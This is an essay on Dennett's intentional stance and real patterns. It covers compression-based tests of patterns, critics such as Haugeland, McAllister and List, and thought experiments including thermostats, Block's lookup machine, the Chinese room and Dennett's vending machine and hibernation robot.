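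Extra options usually favour the Earthling. If the town builds more streets, the number of possible routes home soon becomes enormous, but her prediction stays the same. The number of possible paths grows in the same way for any agent that acts in steps. More options also tend to require more machinery. Dennett observed that when the behaviour a system has to control gains ten per cent more degrees of freedom, the system's internal complexity tends to increase by orders of magnitude. He was discussing how brains might represent the world, but the observation also applies to prediction. Anyone predicting from the physical or design stance must deal with the added machinery, while the Earthling, using the intentional stance, can often leave it out.

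This advantage depends on the goal favouring some outcomes over others. If Mrs Gardner had asked for "something nice to drink", a bigger shop would have made the contents of the bag harder to predict, because more bottles would have satisfied the request.

### Narrowing the options, and getting them wrong

Even in chess, where the goal is clear, the intentional stance often leaves several plausible moves. In *True Believers* Dennett estimated that "perhaps half a dozen" of the many legal moves in a typical position have anything to recommend them. In *Real Patterns* he said that the stance can usually eliminate only ninety per cent of the legal moves, which would leave four out of forty. Both figures are rough estimates.

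A shortlist of four moves is much less useful for predicting a long sequence than for predicting a single move. Suppose the computer's actual move is on its opponent's list 95 per cent of the time, and her mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that her lists will include all of the computer's next ten moves is then about 60 per cent, and she still has to choose among the moves on each list.

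The intentional stance is more reliable for less detailed predictions. Dennett concedes that nobody can use it to predict exactly what a stock trader will buy or the exact words of a politician's speech. But one might be very confident that the trader will avoid utilities that day, or that the politician will support the unions even though his party opposes them.

Predictions of this sort can also be chained. Dennett imagines the US Secretary of State announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Although nothing like it has happened before, anyone can predict that the President will consult the Cabinet and dismiss the Secretary, that a news conference will follow, and that newspapers will print editorials and readers will reply to them. The predictions work because they do not depend on which readers write in or what words they use.

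These predictions rely on the system being reasonably rational, and sometimes it isn't. If the chess computer's circuits have partly melted, working out its best move is pointless, and the physical stance will be more informative. The intentional stance can also fail when nothing is broken but the program is badly designed. If the program in the earlier position never considers its opponent's reply, it will take the undefended knight and lose.

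An opponent who has seen this happen a few times should stop expecting the best move in such positions. She could say that the computer doesn't know about the checkmate, which lets her keep attributing beliefs to it for now. But each new flaw she finds needs another exception, and Dennett accepts that the predictions become more cumbersome until the predictor is really relying on the design stance.

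The program's opponent need not give up the intentional stance altogether. The program may still play sensibly when there is nothing to capture, so in those positions she can keep predicting its move by looking for the best one. In other positions, she can simply predict that it will take whatever is undefended, and use that to set a trap.

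## Whether the beliefs and goals it finds are real

A belief or goal that an observer finds from the intentional stance may be a fact about the system or just a convenience for the observer. A player who says that a chess program wants to win but doesn't know about a checkmate may be describing something in the program, or she may only be using words that help her beat it. An engineer who reads the code will find instructions and stored numbers, and perhaps nothing he would label "wanting to win".

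Dennett's answer was that beliefs are like centres of gravity. A lorry's centre of gravity is a point that a mechanic would never find by taking the lorry apart. But the lorry will tip over if that point is no longer above the area between its wheels, so its designers need to know where it is. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett contrasted this with the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. That point is just as well defined, but nobody can predict anything with it.

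The comparison did not settle the matter, because one critic replied that centres of gravity are useful fictions and another that they are perfectly real. Each thought that this counted against Dennett. He called his own position "mild realism" and set it among four others:

- Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if they are structures in the brain, written in an inner language. Dennett called this "industrial-strength" realism.
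- Donald Davidson was also a realist, but thought that beliefs show up as a pattern in what people do and say. Dennett agreed with most of this.
- Richard Rorty held that the pattern is only in the eyes of the people who see it.
- Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a much better way to predict people, after which science would drop beliefs altogether.

### Six images of one pattern

Dennett first illustrated mild realism with patterns of dots rather than with minds. He printed six images, which he called frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, a program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which made five black squares with gaps between them. Dennett named this pattern "bar code". The program also changed 1 per cent of the dots at random in one frame, 10 per cent in another, 25 per cent in two, 33 per cent in the fifth and 50 per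 cent in the last. The squares are almost perfect with 1 per cent changed, but nobody can see them with 50 per cent changed, because a dot inside a square is then as likely to be white as black.

Dennett thought that a pattern must be something an observer could in principle recognise, so he denied that bar code is present in the last frame, even though one program made all six. To make this precise, he considered how much information it takes to send a frame to someone else. The sender can report the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question) and works for any image. Or she can send the rule for bar code and a list of the dots that break it. If this second message takes fewer than 900 bits, the frame contains a real pattern. Dennett took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description of it is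 much shorter than the series itself.

Dennett did not give the lengths of these messages, but they are easy to work out. At 1 per cent noise, nine of the frame's 900 dots are wrong. Ten bits can identify any dot, so a plain list of the nine takes 90 bits. Plain lists become wasteful as noise increases. At 10 per cent the list would take 900 bits, as many as the whole frame, and at 25 per cent it would take 2,250.

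A better code takes advantage of the fact that wrong dots are rarer than right ones. If a fraction *p* of the dots is wrong, the most efficient code needs about 900 × H(*p*) bits for the corrections, where

H(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

This quantity, the binary entropy, measures how uncertain the receiver is about a single dot. It is 0 if the dots are never wrong and 1 if they are wrong half the time.

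| Dots changed | Bits for the corrections | Bits saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

The message must also include the rule for bar code. If the rule takes 30 bits, the total at 33 per cent noise is 853 bits, fewer than the 900 needed to report every dot, so the bar code pattern is still present even though a third of the dots contradict it. At 50 per cent noise the total is 930 bits, so the sender would do better to report every dot.

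With a 30-bit rule, the saving disappears at about 39 per cent noise. In a frame ten times as large, it would last until about 47 per cent, because the same 30 bits would cover more dots. A faint pattern may therefore need a lot of data before it saves anything. The same should hold for a goal that only slightly affects what an agent does, so a year of records might justify attributing the goal even if a week of records didn't.

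Whether a shorter description exists is a mathematical fact that no observer can change. If someone rewrote a noisy frame as a string of letters and digits, hardly anyone would notice the pattern, but it would still be there. Dennett counted a pattern as real if a shorter description exists "whether or not anyone can concoct it". *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (Gładziejewski, 2025) explains that the observer's needs matter when she chooses among the many shorter descriptions. She may prefer one that is quick to use over one that makes fewer mistakes.

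### Gliders in a determined world

Dots on a page don't do anything, so Dennett turned next to the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a fixed rule determines whether each cell is on or off at each tick. Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. For example, a group of five cells called a glider returns to the same shape after four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal.

Cells stay where they are and only switch on and off, so strictly speaking the glider hasn't moved. But someone who thinks of it as a moving object can work out in her head that in 400 ticks it will be a hundred cells further along the diagonal. To get the same answer by applying the rule, she would have to update at least the 25 cells in and around the glider at every tick, or 10,000 updates in all.

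The quick prediction can be wrong, because stray cells may break the glider up and an arrangement called an eater can destroy it in four ticks. Unlike the rule for cells, predictions about gliders therefore need a proviso such as "if nothing gets in the way". The grid is deterministic, so the mistakes come from leaving out whatever else is on it. Predictions about people can fail in the same way, as the Earthling's would have if the dinner guest's car had crashed.

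Dennett also rejected the view that neurons do everything and beliefs cause nothing. He asked readers to compare how well a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window would draw crowds in New York and in Tokyo. The sign will produce the belief that lunch is free more reliably in New York, and what passers-by take it to mean will affect the crowd more than the colour of its lettering does. An experimenter could vary the belief and watch the crowd change, which is a standard way to identify causes.

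Fodor could reply that all this order must come from something equally orderly in the brain. Dennett's six frames did come from an orderly source, a program that drew perfect bars and then added noise. But he also made similar bars without any such plan. He began with five fuzzy clouds of black dots, then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. The clouds gradually became bars with fairly sharp edges, although no step was an instruction to draw a bar. So the order in a person's beliefs could also be the combined effect of many small processes. Whether brains work like this is an empirical question that Dennett's example doesn't settle.

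### Two observers and no further fact

To show how much depends on the observer, Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones relies on a plain bar code pattern and expects to be wrong often. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, but his calculations are much harder. Brown says his pattern is the real one. Jones points out that his own simpler method lets him place more bets in the same time, and that he is getting just as rich. Dennett thought both patterns were real.

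Dennett also used betting to reply to Rorty. Astrologers find elaborate patterns too, and many people believe in them, but Dennett says that people have got rich only by selling astrology to others, never by betting on it.

Gładziejewski uses a sixteen-digit series, 0110111001101110, to show how one can score descriptions by adding the number of digits in the repeated part to the number of mistakes. He doesn't mention that two descriptions of this series tie. Repeating 01101110 twice scores eight, with eight digits and no mistakes. Repeating 10 eight times also scores eight, with two digits and six mistakes. The two descriptions differ on six of the sixteen digits. They tie only because Gładziejewski, for simplicity, counts each mistake as one bit. If mistakes counted for more, the exact description would score better, and if they counted for less, the short one would. Jones and Brown are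 in effect disagreeing about how much a mistake should count.

The claim becomes more controversial when Jones and Brown attribute beliefs to the same person, whom Dennett calls Ella. Suppose both predict a thousand of her choices and agree on nine hundred. On the other hundred, each is right fifty times, and nothing shows in advance which of them will be right. Each treats his own errors as noise. Dennett held that Ella's behavior would then contain two different and equally real patterns, and that there would be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs is really hers.

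Dennett held this view even in a case where Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, Jones predicts that she won't, and Brown is right. He accepted that the evidence just beforehand would favour Brown, but he didn't think this showed that Brown had understood her better. Both men had agreed to ignore such fine details to make prediction practical, and someone who tracks them has moved to the design or physical stance. Brown's interpretation may also do worse than Jones's on other occasions.

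Davidson also thought that more than one interpretation of a person could be correct, but he compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett found this too reassuring, because Jones and Brown disagree about what Ella will do, while people who use different temperature scales don't disagree about whether water will freeze tonight.

Dennett's argument shows at most that such a tie is possible. Ella is an invented example, and he conceded that in many cases further evidence would favor one interpretation. He also thought some interpretations are simply wrong. In one of his examples, an interpreter insists that a woman didn't believe a gun was loaded because she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and then has to explain why she would think that. An interpretation that needs more and more excuses like this no longer saves any effort.

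### What else a pattern might need

The philosopher John Haugeland argued in "Pattern and Being" that an efficient description is not enough to make something an object. There must also be standards it could fail to meet, so that an observer can discover her mistakes. His model was chess, as Henry Jackman explains in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*. Players can recognise rooks and queens because they know the game's standards. If a supposed rook moves diagonally, then the observer has misidentified it, a player has cheated, or they are playing some other game. Bar code has no such standards, so a dot of the wrong colour is just added to the list of corrections, however long the list gets.

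Beliefs do seem to meet Haugeland's requirement. A contributor to Streetlight's *Reading for Feburary* (2016), an online discussion of his paper, identifies the standard as rationality, which the intentional stance already assumes. A predictor who attributes a belief to a system must expect that belief to fit the system's other beliefs and its behavior. If she keeps finding that nothing fits, she has reason to think she misread the system or that it has no beliefs.

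Haugeland's requirement therefore supports Dennett on beliefs more than it undermines him, though it suggests that the six frames are too simple to stand for a mind. One difficulty with the requirement is that the standards of chess exist because people adopted them. Jackman argues that Haugeland's account of how we relate to the world remains close to conventionalism, without the robust objectivity Haugeland wanted.

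Dennett declined to argue about ontology, the study of what exists. In *Back from the Drawing Board* (1993), his reply to a volume of critics, he remarked that Haugeland saw him as contributing to ontology, but described himself as "shy about drawing ultimate conclusions about Reality" and content with the ordinary scientific picture of the world. That is consistent with *Real Patterns*, where he asked only whether beliefs are as real as electrons or centres of gravity. However, this barely answers the question of what makes any of these things real.

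Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, complained that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to support realism about the mind. He also thought that Dennett avoided explaining exactly how beliefs relate to the physical levels below them. Tyler Millhouse's "Really Real Patterns" (2021) offers a way to explain this relation. According to the Santa Fe Institute's research brief *Really Real Patterns*, Millhouse holds that the more complex the interpretation needed to find a pattern in a physical system, the less real the pattern is likely to be. He measures complexity by the length of the computer program needed to translate the system's physical states faithfully into the states of the pattern.

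A stone's molecules are always moving, so someone could write a dictionary that matches their successive arrangements to the moves of a famous chess game. But the dictionary would need a separate entry for each move, and its author would have to know the game already, so the information about the game would come from the dictionary rather than the stone. With a real chess computer, a short program can read the position from the machine's memory, and the same program will work for games that nobody has played yet.

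Millhouse's test is stricter than Dennett's because it applies to the machine's internal workings as well as its behavior. Two programs that always make the same moves could therefore get different results. The test is also harder to apply, because there is no general method for finding the shortest possible program. An investigator can prove that a short translation exists by writing one, but if she finds only a long one, a shorter one may still exist.

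### If any pattern is real

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, rejects the idea of a line between real and unreal patterns. He points out that any set of data is the sum of any pattern one likes and whatever remains when one subtracts it. Oceanographers divide the height of the sea in this way, treating the other patterns as noise when they pick out one. They attribute a huge bulge at the equator to the earth's rotation, and broad hills and valleys, such as a difference of some 150 metres between Iceland and Sri Lanka, to uneven gravity. The sea is also about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, and they explain differences on this scale by tides, winds and the density of the water.

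Noise can also turn out to be useful. Astronomers who studied starlight used to ignore the dark lines that ozone in the earth's atmosphere left in their records. Elizabeth Griffin later used the same records to work out ozone levels during the twentieth century. McAllister argues that every component of the data, including those that interest nobody, must have a cause in the world. He concludes that all patterns are real unless someone can find an objective mark that separates real patterns from the rest.

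He rejects both tests of a real pattern that he finds in Dennett. Successful prediction fails as a test because every pattern fits new data with some noise, and any limit on the acceptable amount would be arbitrary. Economy of description fails because it depends on what else is going on. Suppose the moon raises a slight tide in a harbour. In calm weather, a description of the water level that mentions the tide will be short. In a storm, the waves may swamp the tide, and a description that omits it may be shorter, although the moon is still pulling on the water.

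Dennett has a fair reply about prediction. Jones and Brown only have to predict better than chance, and chance is not an arbitrary threshold. A pattern that gets half of all black-or-white dots wrong is useless to a gambler, whatever his preferences.

Dennett required only a description shorter than listing every dot, not the shortest one possible. Several patterns can therefore be real in the same data, as in the oceanographers' case. But there are 2<sup>900</sup> possible frames and fewer than 2<sup>890</sup> messages shorter than 890 bits, so fewer than one frame in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. Someone who claims to see a face in a random frame will nearly always need so many corrections that her description is no shorter than listing every dot.

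The harbour example still shows that a cause can be at work without leaving a usable pattern. This counts against Dennett only if each real pattern has to reveal a separate structure in the world, as McAllister assumes. Dennett did not require this of beliefs, which he thought might result from many small processes at once. But McAllister's argument is a good reason not to infer that a single part of a machine contains a goal just because that goal predicts the machine's behaviour.

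Other philosophers have tried to limit the number of real patterns, or have denied that there is a problem. According to McAllister, James Ladyman and Don Ross count a pattern as real only if no other real pattern could do the same job more efficiently. He objects that this leaves at most one real pattern in any set of data, and that they give no reason to expect only one. Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, thinks that critics who invent perverse patterns misunderstand the definition, which was never meant to sort good examples from bad ones. She thinks scientists need their own methods for that. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, is also sympathetic, but finds that real patterns are only part of the answer in physics and that mathematical structure has to supply the rest.

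### Evidence of agency or its definition

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps Dennett's method but interprets its success differently. For Dennett, successful prediction is what makes something an intentional system. List expects many people to feel that this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the stance's success as evidence that a system is an agent, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. The licence doesn't give its holder that ability, and some people can drive without one. List also compares agency with gravity, which physicists believe in because it explains how things move, though they don't think gravity consists in the success of that explanation.

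The two views usually agree about a given machine, but they can differ when the stance predicts well for the wrong reason. Suppose that staff at Andon Labs had secretly typed all the office shopkeeper's messages. Customers could still have predicted "the model" very well by attributing goals to it, though the agent was a person at a keyboard. List can say that good evidence misled them. Dennett could reply that the system they were predicting included the person. But he would then need a way to decide what belongs to the system, and the customers' successful predictions don't provide one.

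List's version also makes it easier to describe an agent that nobody can predict, such as a machine with goals so unfamiliar that no observer has thought of attributing them to it. For List, the observers would lack evidence. Dennett can say something similar, since he allowed that a pattern may exist before anyone finds it.

Some people object that talk of a machine's goals is only a useful "as if", because the machine just runs an algorithm. List replies that the same system can be described correctly at several levels. Biologists can describe a voter as a mass of cells and chemical signals, but political scientists still explain her vote by what she wanted. So a machine that runs an algorithm can also have goals. To judge whether a particular machine does, List considers whether the intentional stance explains its behaviour well, and especially whether any other explanation would work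 equally well.

List's amendment has a drawback, because he has to define agency independently of the stance's success. He defines an agent as something that acts towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. A belief represents how things are, and a desire represents how they should become. Anyone who applies this definition to a machine has to work out which of its internal states represent anything, which is harder than counting correct predictions.

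Some of these disputes should be easier to settle for artificial agents than for Ella. Anthropic could put thousands of copies of the shopkeeping model in the same situation, change one detail at a time, and see whether the goal of making a profit or the goal of pleasing customers better predicts what they do.

But even unlimited testing might not decide between two interpretations. Dennett described two people who agree about everything a device will do but disagree about which program it is running, and therefore about which of its outputs are errors. He thought the question of which program it was really running had no answer. If the two accounts of the shopkeeper likewise predicted all the same behavior, Dennett would think there was nothing left to discover about what it wanted, whereas List could still look for evidence in the model's internal states.

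## Objections from inner structure, meaning and irrationality

If anything predictable from the intentional stance has beliefs, then a thermostat may have some. Dennett was willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and even fewer desires. Many philosophers thought this showed his definition was far too broad.

### What a thermostat believes

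The thermostat is harder to exclude from the class of believers than the lectern. Someone who knows nothing about its wiring can assume it wants the room at 20 degrees and correctly predict that the boiler will come on if a window blows open in January. An engineer doesn't need the intentional stance here, but Dennett couldn't exclude the thermostat for that reason, because he thought it intolerable for something to be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one.

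Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter test he called the unity condition. Explanations from physics or chemistry usually go deeper than explanations from beliefs and desires. Bennett therefore thinks talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it brings together episodes that no single mechanism explains.

Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Another animal gets food by running, swimming, climbing and killing, and it responds to many different smells and sounds. A physiologist could explain each episode separately, but they are alike in that the animal could get food by doing something, and did it. Bennett allows for mistakes by also counting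 situations that merely seem, to the animal's senses, like ones where food is available.

The unity condition also helps us decide which beliefs and desires to attribute. A monkey that gives an alarm call might want the others to climb a tree, or it might want them to think that a leopard is near. If it calls only when climbing would help, the simpler desire is enough to explain its calls. If it also calls when the others could use the news of a leopard in different ways, Bennett thinks there is a case for attributing the more complicated one.

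A thermostat fails the condition, because one mechanism links its sensor to its switch and explains everything it does.

Dennett objected in his reply to Bennett, *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), that one theorist's unifying concept may be another's shorthand for a "mere disjunction of tropisms". A tropism is an automatic response, such as a plant's turning towards light. The food-seeking animal might have forty of these, each as simple as the tentacle movement, and someone could list them all without mentioning food.

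But the list covers only what the animal has already done. If it now smells food underground, the goal of getting food gives us a reason to expect it to dig, but the list doesn't. Bennett adds that this prediction needs some support, since the forty responses might all have led to food by coincidence. Natural selection or the animal's ability to learn could provide that support, and Dennett agreed.

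Dennett had also asked, in *True Believers*, what the thermostat's supposed beliefs are about. They can hardly be about heat, because the same device would regulate the water in a tank if it were attached to a float and a valve instead of a temperature sensor and a boiler. With other attachments it could regulate the speed of a train. Its inner workings are the same in all three jobs, so the most anyone can say is that it "believes" some quantity is too high or too low.

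Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, an ear so that people can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses the boiler fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without alteration. A device that looks for shivering people and compares fuel prices is no use for filling a tank, for example. Eventually it would work almost only in a heated building, and Dennett is then prepared to say it has beliefs about heat and about this very room. He thinks there is no single moment at which it starts to have them.

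The improved thermostat would meet Bennett's condition too. It detects cold in several unrelated ways and responds in several ways, so no single link between a stimulus and a movement covers all the cases. Bennett and Dennett therefore disagree mainly about the plain thermostat, and their disagreement doesn't affect predictions of how thermostats behave. Bennett accepts that the condition comes in degrees but thinks some things don't meet it at all, while Dennett keeps the thermostat at the bottom of the scale.

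Bennett quotes Dennett's remark that confirming a much too simple mechanical explanation "really does disconfirm" the account in terms of beliefs. If so, a machine's inner mechanism can count against its having beliefs, even when its behaviour is impressive.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block described an imaginary machine that behaves impressively but has almost nothing inside. His main target was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Block first improved the test so that intelligence no longer depended on how easily the judge could be fooled. In his version, a machine has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

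The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is vast but finite, because English has a limited number of words. In Block's thought experiment, a large team of programmers picks out the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might choose those that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. A machine stores the chosen conversations. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth.

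The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but it only matches and copies. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. He concludes that sensible behaviour is not enough for intelligence, because the way a system produces its behaviour also matters.

The example raises the same problem for Dennett's definition of a believer. A judge could make many reliable predictions about the machine's side of the conversation by working out what Aunt Bertha would believe and want. By the test in *True Believers*, the machine would have Aunt Bertha's beliefs.

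Block accepts that Martians could be intelligent even if they processed information quite differently from humans. He claims only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up every reply, rule intelligence out. He also accepts that people could build an intelligent machine by giving it ways to learn and solve problems. But if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers must have thought of it first.

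The obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose the judge's remarks are each ten words long and that, on average, ten different words could plausibly come next at each point. This gives 10<sup>10</sup> possible remarks. If the machine stores just one reply to each, it needs 10<sup>10</sup> replies for the first remark alone. Each of those can lead to another 10<sup>10</sup> remarks, and the number grows as follows:

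| Remarks by the judge | Replies to store |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10<sup>10</sup> |
| 2 | 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 5 | 10<sup>50</sup> |
| 8 | 10<sup>80</sup> |
| 120 | 10<sup>1200</sup> |

The earth contains roughly 10<sup>50</sup> atoms, about one for each reply the machine would need for a conversation with five remarks from the judge. The judge could type those five remarks, fifty words in all, in little more than a minute. Eight remarks would require about as many replies as there are atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at 10<sup>80</sup>. In an hour, a judge who typed forty words a minute for half the time would make 120 remarks. These counts of replies are too low, because the judge may also type nonsense and the machine has to respond sensibly to it.

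Any real machine that converses well for an hour must therefore use a more compact method. Addition is a simpler example. A table of the sums of every pair of numbers with up to ten digits would have 10<sup>20</sup> entries. The method children learn at school needs only a hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. If a pocket calculator adds all these numbers correctly, nobody needs to open it to know that it isn't using the table.

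Dennett made a similar point about brains. A brain is finite and compact, yet it can keep learning new words and behaviour, so he thought it must have some economical and extendable way of representing things. His definition mentions only behaviour, but he denied that it ignores inner structure, because very few kinds of mechanism could produce behaviour as varied as a person's.

This is a good reply for conclusions about actual machines. But Block was attacking a definition, and a definition of belief should hold even for machines that nobody could build, just as a definition of a triangle covers triangles too big to draw. Dennett could accept that the impossible machine would have beliefs, which few people will find attractive, or he could say that the pattern in its replies is real but belongs to the programmers. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, through which a person hears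 each question and thinks of an answer. But the lookup machine's programmers never hear the judge's questions, because they finished their work before the conversation began. If Dennett attributes the beliefs to the programmers, he has to explain why the machine can use them without the programmers' help.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. This argument has to identify something in the behaviour that shows the lack. One candidate is that the machine has nothing to say after the hour it was programmed for. But Block points out that the programmers could in principle prepare for a test of any given length, and people don't go on talking for ever either.

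Small tables of this kind do exist. Chess programs often store good opening moves, and some can look up perfect play for any position with seven or fewer pieces. An opponent can predict a stored move by looking for the best one, just as she would if the program had calculated it. The difference appears when there are more pieces, because the table has no entry and the program has to calculate. The intentional stance can therefore give a false impression of what a machine can do if every test uses a stored case. An examiner can guard against this by setting problems that nobody could have prepared for.

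### Borrowed meanings

Even a machine that works out its own replies may not understand them. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but has instructions in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and the instructions tell him which characters to pass back, identified only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what the man does, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

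Searle's view relies on a distinction between original and derived intentionality. An encyclopedia is about thousands of things, but only because people write it and use it to find things out, so its intentionality is derived from theirs. It would still be derived if they put the encyclopedia on a computer that answered typed questions. A person's belief that it is raining, by contrast, seems to be about the rain without anyone else having to interpret it. Searle allows that a machine could have original intentionality, since he regards the brain as a kind of machine, but he denies that a machine could get it just by running a program.

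Dennett rejected the distinction. His argument begins with an American soft-drink machine. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine enters a state Dennett calls Q and accepts the coin. If a metal slug of the right size and weight puts the machine into state Q, this is a mistake only because the machine's owners want quarters. Nothing in the mechanism makes it a detector of quarters rather than a detector of quarters-or-slugs.

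Dennett then imagines moving the machine to Panama. He learned from a coin dealer that standard vending machines could not tell American quarters from the Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck both from the same stock. In Panama the machine goes into the same physical state as before, state Q, but quarter-balboas are now the right coins and American quarters are the slugs. Dennett says that if the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, then state Q means that a quarter-balboa has been detected, from the first coin onwards. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa means nothing, and the state acquires its new meaning when someone puts the machine to use.

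Searle could agree with all of this, since a vending machine's meanings are plainly borrowed. So Dennett next asks readers to imagine someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can only do so by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. Someone has to protect the capsule and supply it with energy for about four hundred years, and the sleeper can't count on her descendants to do it. She puts the capsule inside a giant robot. She will be unconscious and unable to steer the robot, so she has to build the control into it. The robot must find its own energy, recognise danger, make plans and perhaps form alliances with other robots. It may even adopt projects that she would have hated.

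Dennett argues that if everything the robot's states mean is borrowed from the sleeper, then human meanings are borrowed too. He follows the biologist Richard Dawkins in regarding living things as survival machines for their genes. Genes can't respond to events quickly or intelligently, so natural selection has produced bodies and brains that can. Like the robot, people can take up projects that don't serve their original purpose. Anyone who denies that the robot has original intentionality because of where its purposes came from should deny that people have it, for the same reason.

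Natural selection has no purposes or thoughts of its own, which is awkward for this argument. Dennett agreed that it has none, but held that it can still select a thing for a reason. For instance, it favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make.

Bennett thinks the appeal to evolution is unnecessary. People attributed beliefs to each other for centuries before anyone had thought of natural selection. He also shows how to identify a mistake without knowing an animal's history. Suppose an animal snaps up flies, and sometimes bits of bark that the wind blows past. It may be mistaking the bark for flies, or it may just want small dark objects. An observer can look at the rest of its behaviour to find out. If it also catches flies in other ways but ignores bark at every other opportunity, it is probably after flies and the bark was a mistake.

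Bennett also complains that a vending machine is too simple to tell us anything about error, and that it doesn't even pursue a goal as a thermostat does, because it does nothing to get coins. Dennett replied that he had chosen the machine for its simplicity, so that nobody would be tempted to look for hidden facts about what its states really mean. He challenged his opponents to say what creates such facts in more complicated cases.

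Bennett's method for identifying mistakes seems right, and it is useful for machines whose origins are obscure. It also weakens Dennett's claim that what a creature means depends on what natural selection designed it for. The word "derived" is a further problem, because an encyclopedia gets its meaning from people who meant something, whereas natural selection never meant anything and so had no meaning to pass on. Searle can therefore agree that natural selection produced human brains without accepting that human meanings are derived.

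But if human meaning arose that way, it came from a process that had no meaning, so it is hard to see why having a designer should prevent a machine from having meanings of its own. The philosopher Fred Dretske, who shared some of Searle's doubts about computers, told Dennett that an artefact could not have original intentionality when new but could acquire it by learning. Jerry Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the time when a state is acquiring its meaning and the time when it can be mistaken, and he doubted that learning has such a line.

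Dennett's story about the robot doesn't answer Searle's Chinese room argument, because the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't depend on who wrote his instructions. One could extend the treatment of the thermostat to the room by connecting the room to cameras and mechanical arms, which would link its symbols to the world. Searle replied that the man would only receive more symbols he didn't understand. Others say that the whole room, rather than the man, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions and still know no Chinese. An experiment won't settle the matter, since both sides agree about how the room would behave.

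### Predicting mistakes

The intentional stance starts by assuming that a system is rational. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, argues that this makes the stance unable to describe some of the most ordinary facts about people. People often reason badly, and others explain their behavior by saying so, but it makes no sense to say that an ideally rational system has reasoned badly.

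If a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little change, Dennett's account suggests that she should first suspect an unusual belief or desire. Perhaps the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or wants to cheat her. Stich thinks she will first assume that he isn't yet very good at sums.

Stich also shows that blame can depend on describing such limits correctly. He imagines a safety engineer called Oscar who fails to stop an operation that causes an explosion. Oscar's data implied that the operation was dangerous, but nobody could have worked this out until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. An ideally rational engineer would have drawn the conclusion at once, but it would be absurd to blame Oscar for missing it. His colleague Otto has memorised the rule that a red light means he must evacuate the building. Otto could not excuse himself by saying that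 he saw the light and remembered the rule, but that evacuating never occurred to him.

Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work, which he calls the hard line and the soft line. On the hard line, a system can't be described in terms of beliefs where it stops being rational, and the predictor has to fall back on the design stance or the physical stance. Stich objects that we can coherently say that a man has miscalculated his bank balance. He adds that psychologists would have to give up much of their research on reasoning, because it describes people's errors in terms of their beliefs.

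Dennett sometimes defended the assumption of rationality by saying that natural selection favours creatures with mostly true beliefs. Stich replies that it favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill after eating one berry may do well to treat every similar berry as poisonous, even if most are harmless.

The soft line allows a predictor to start by assuming perfect rationality and then allow for particular weaknesses, such as a poor memory. Dennett was not always comfortable with this, and once compared it to adding a rule to chess that a game still counts as legal if it has no more than a certain number of illegal moves. He later accepted that people learn much about each other's weaknesses from experience, but insisted that they add this knowledge to a framework based on rationality.

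A chess program with a known flaw is a good test of the soft line. Suppose the program looks only two moves ahead, at its own move and its opponent's reply, and then adds up the pieces, counting a pawn as one point and a bishop as three. Its bishop is trapped, and the opponent will take it next turn. But the program can sacrifice two pawns with check, one after the other. Each time, the opponent must answer the check by taking the pawn before it can take the bishop.

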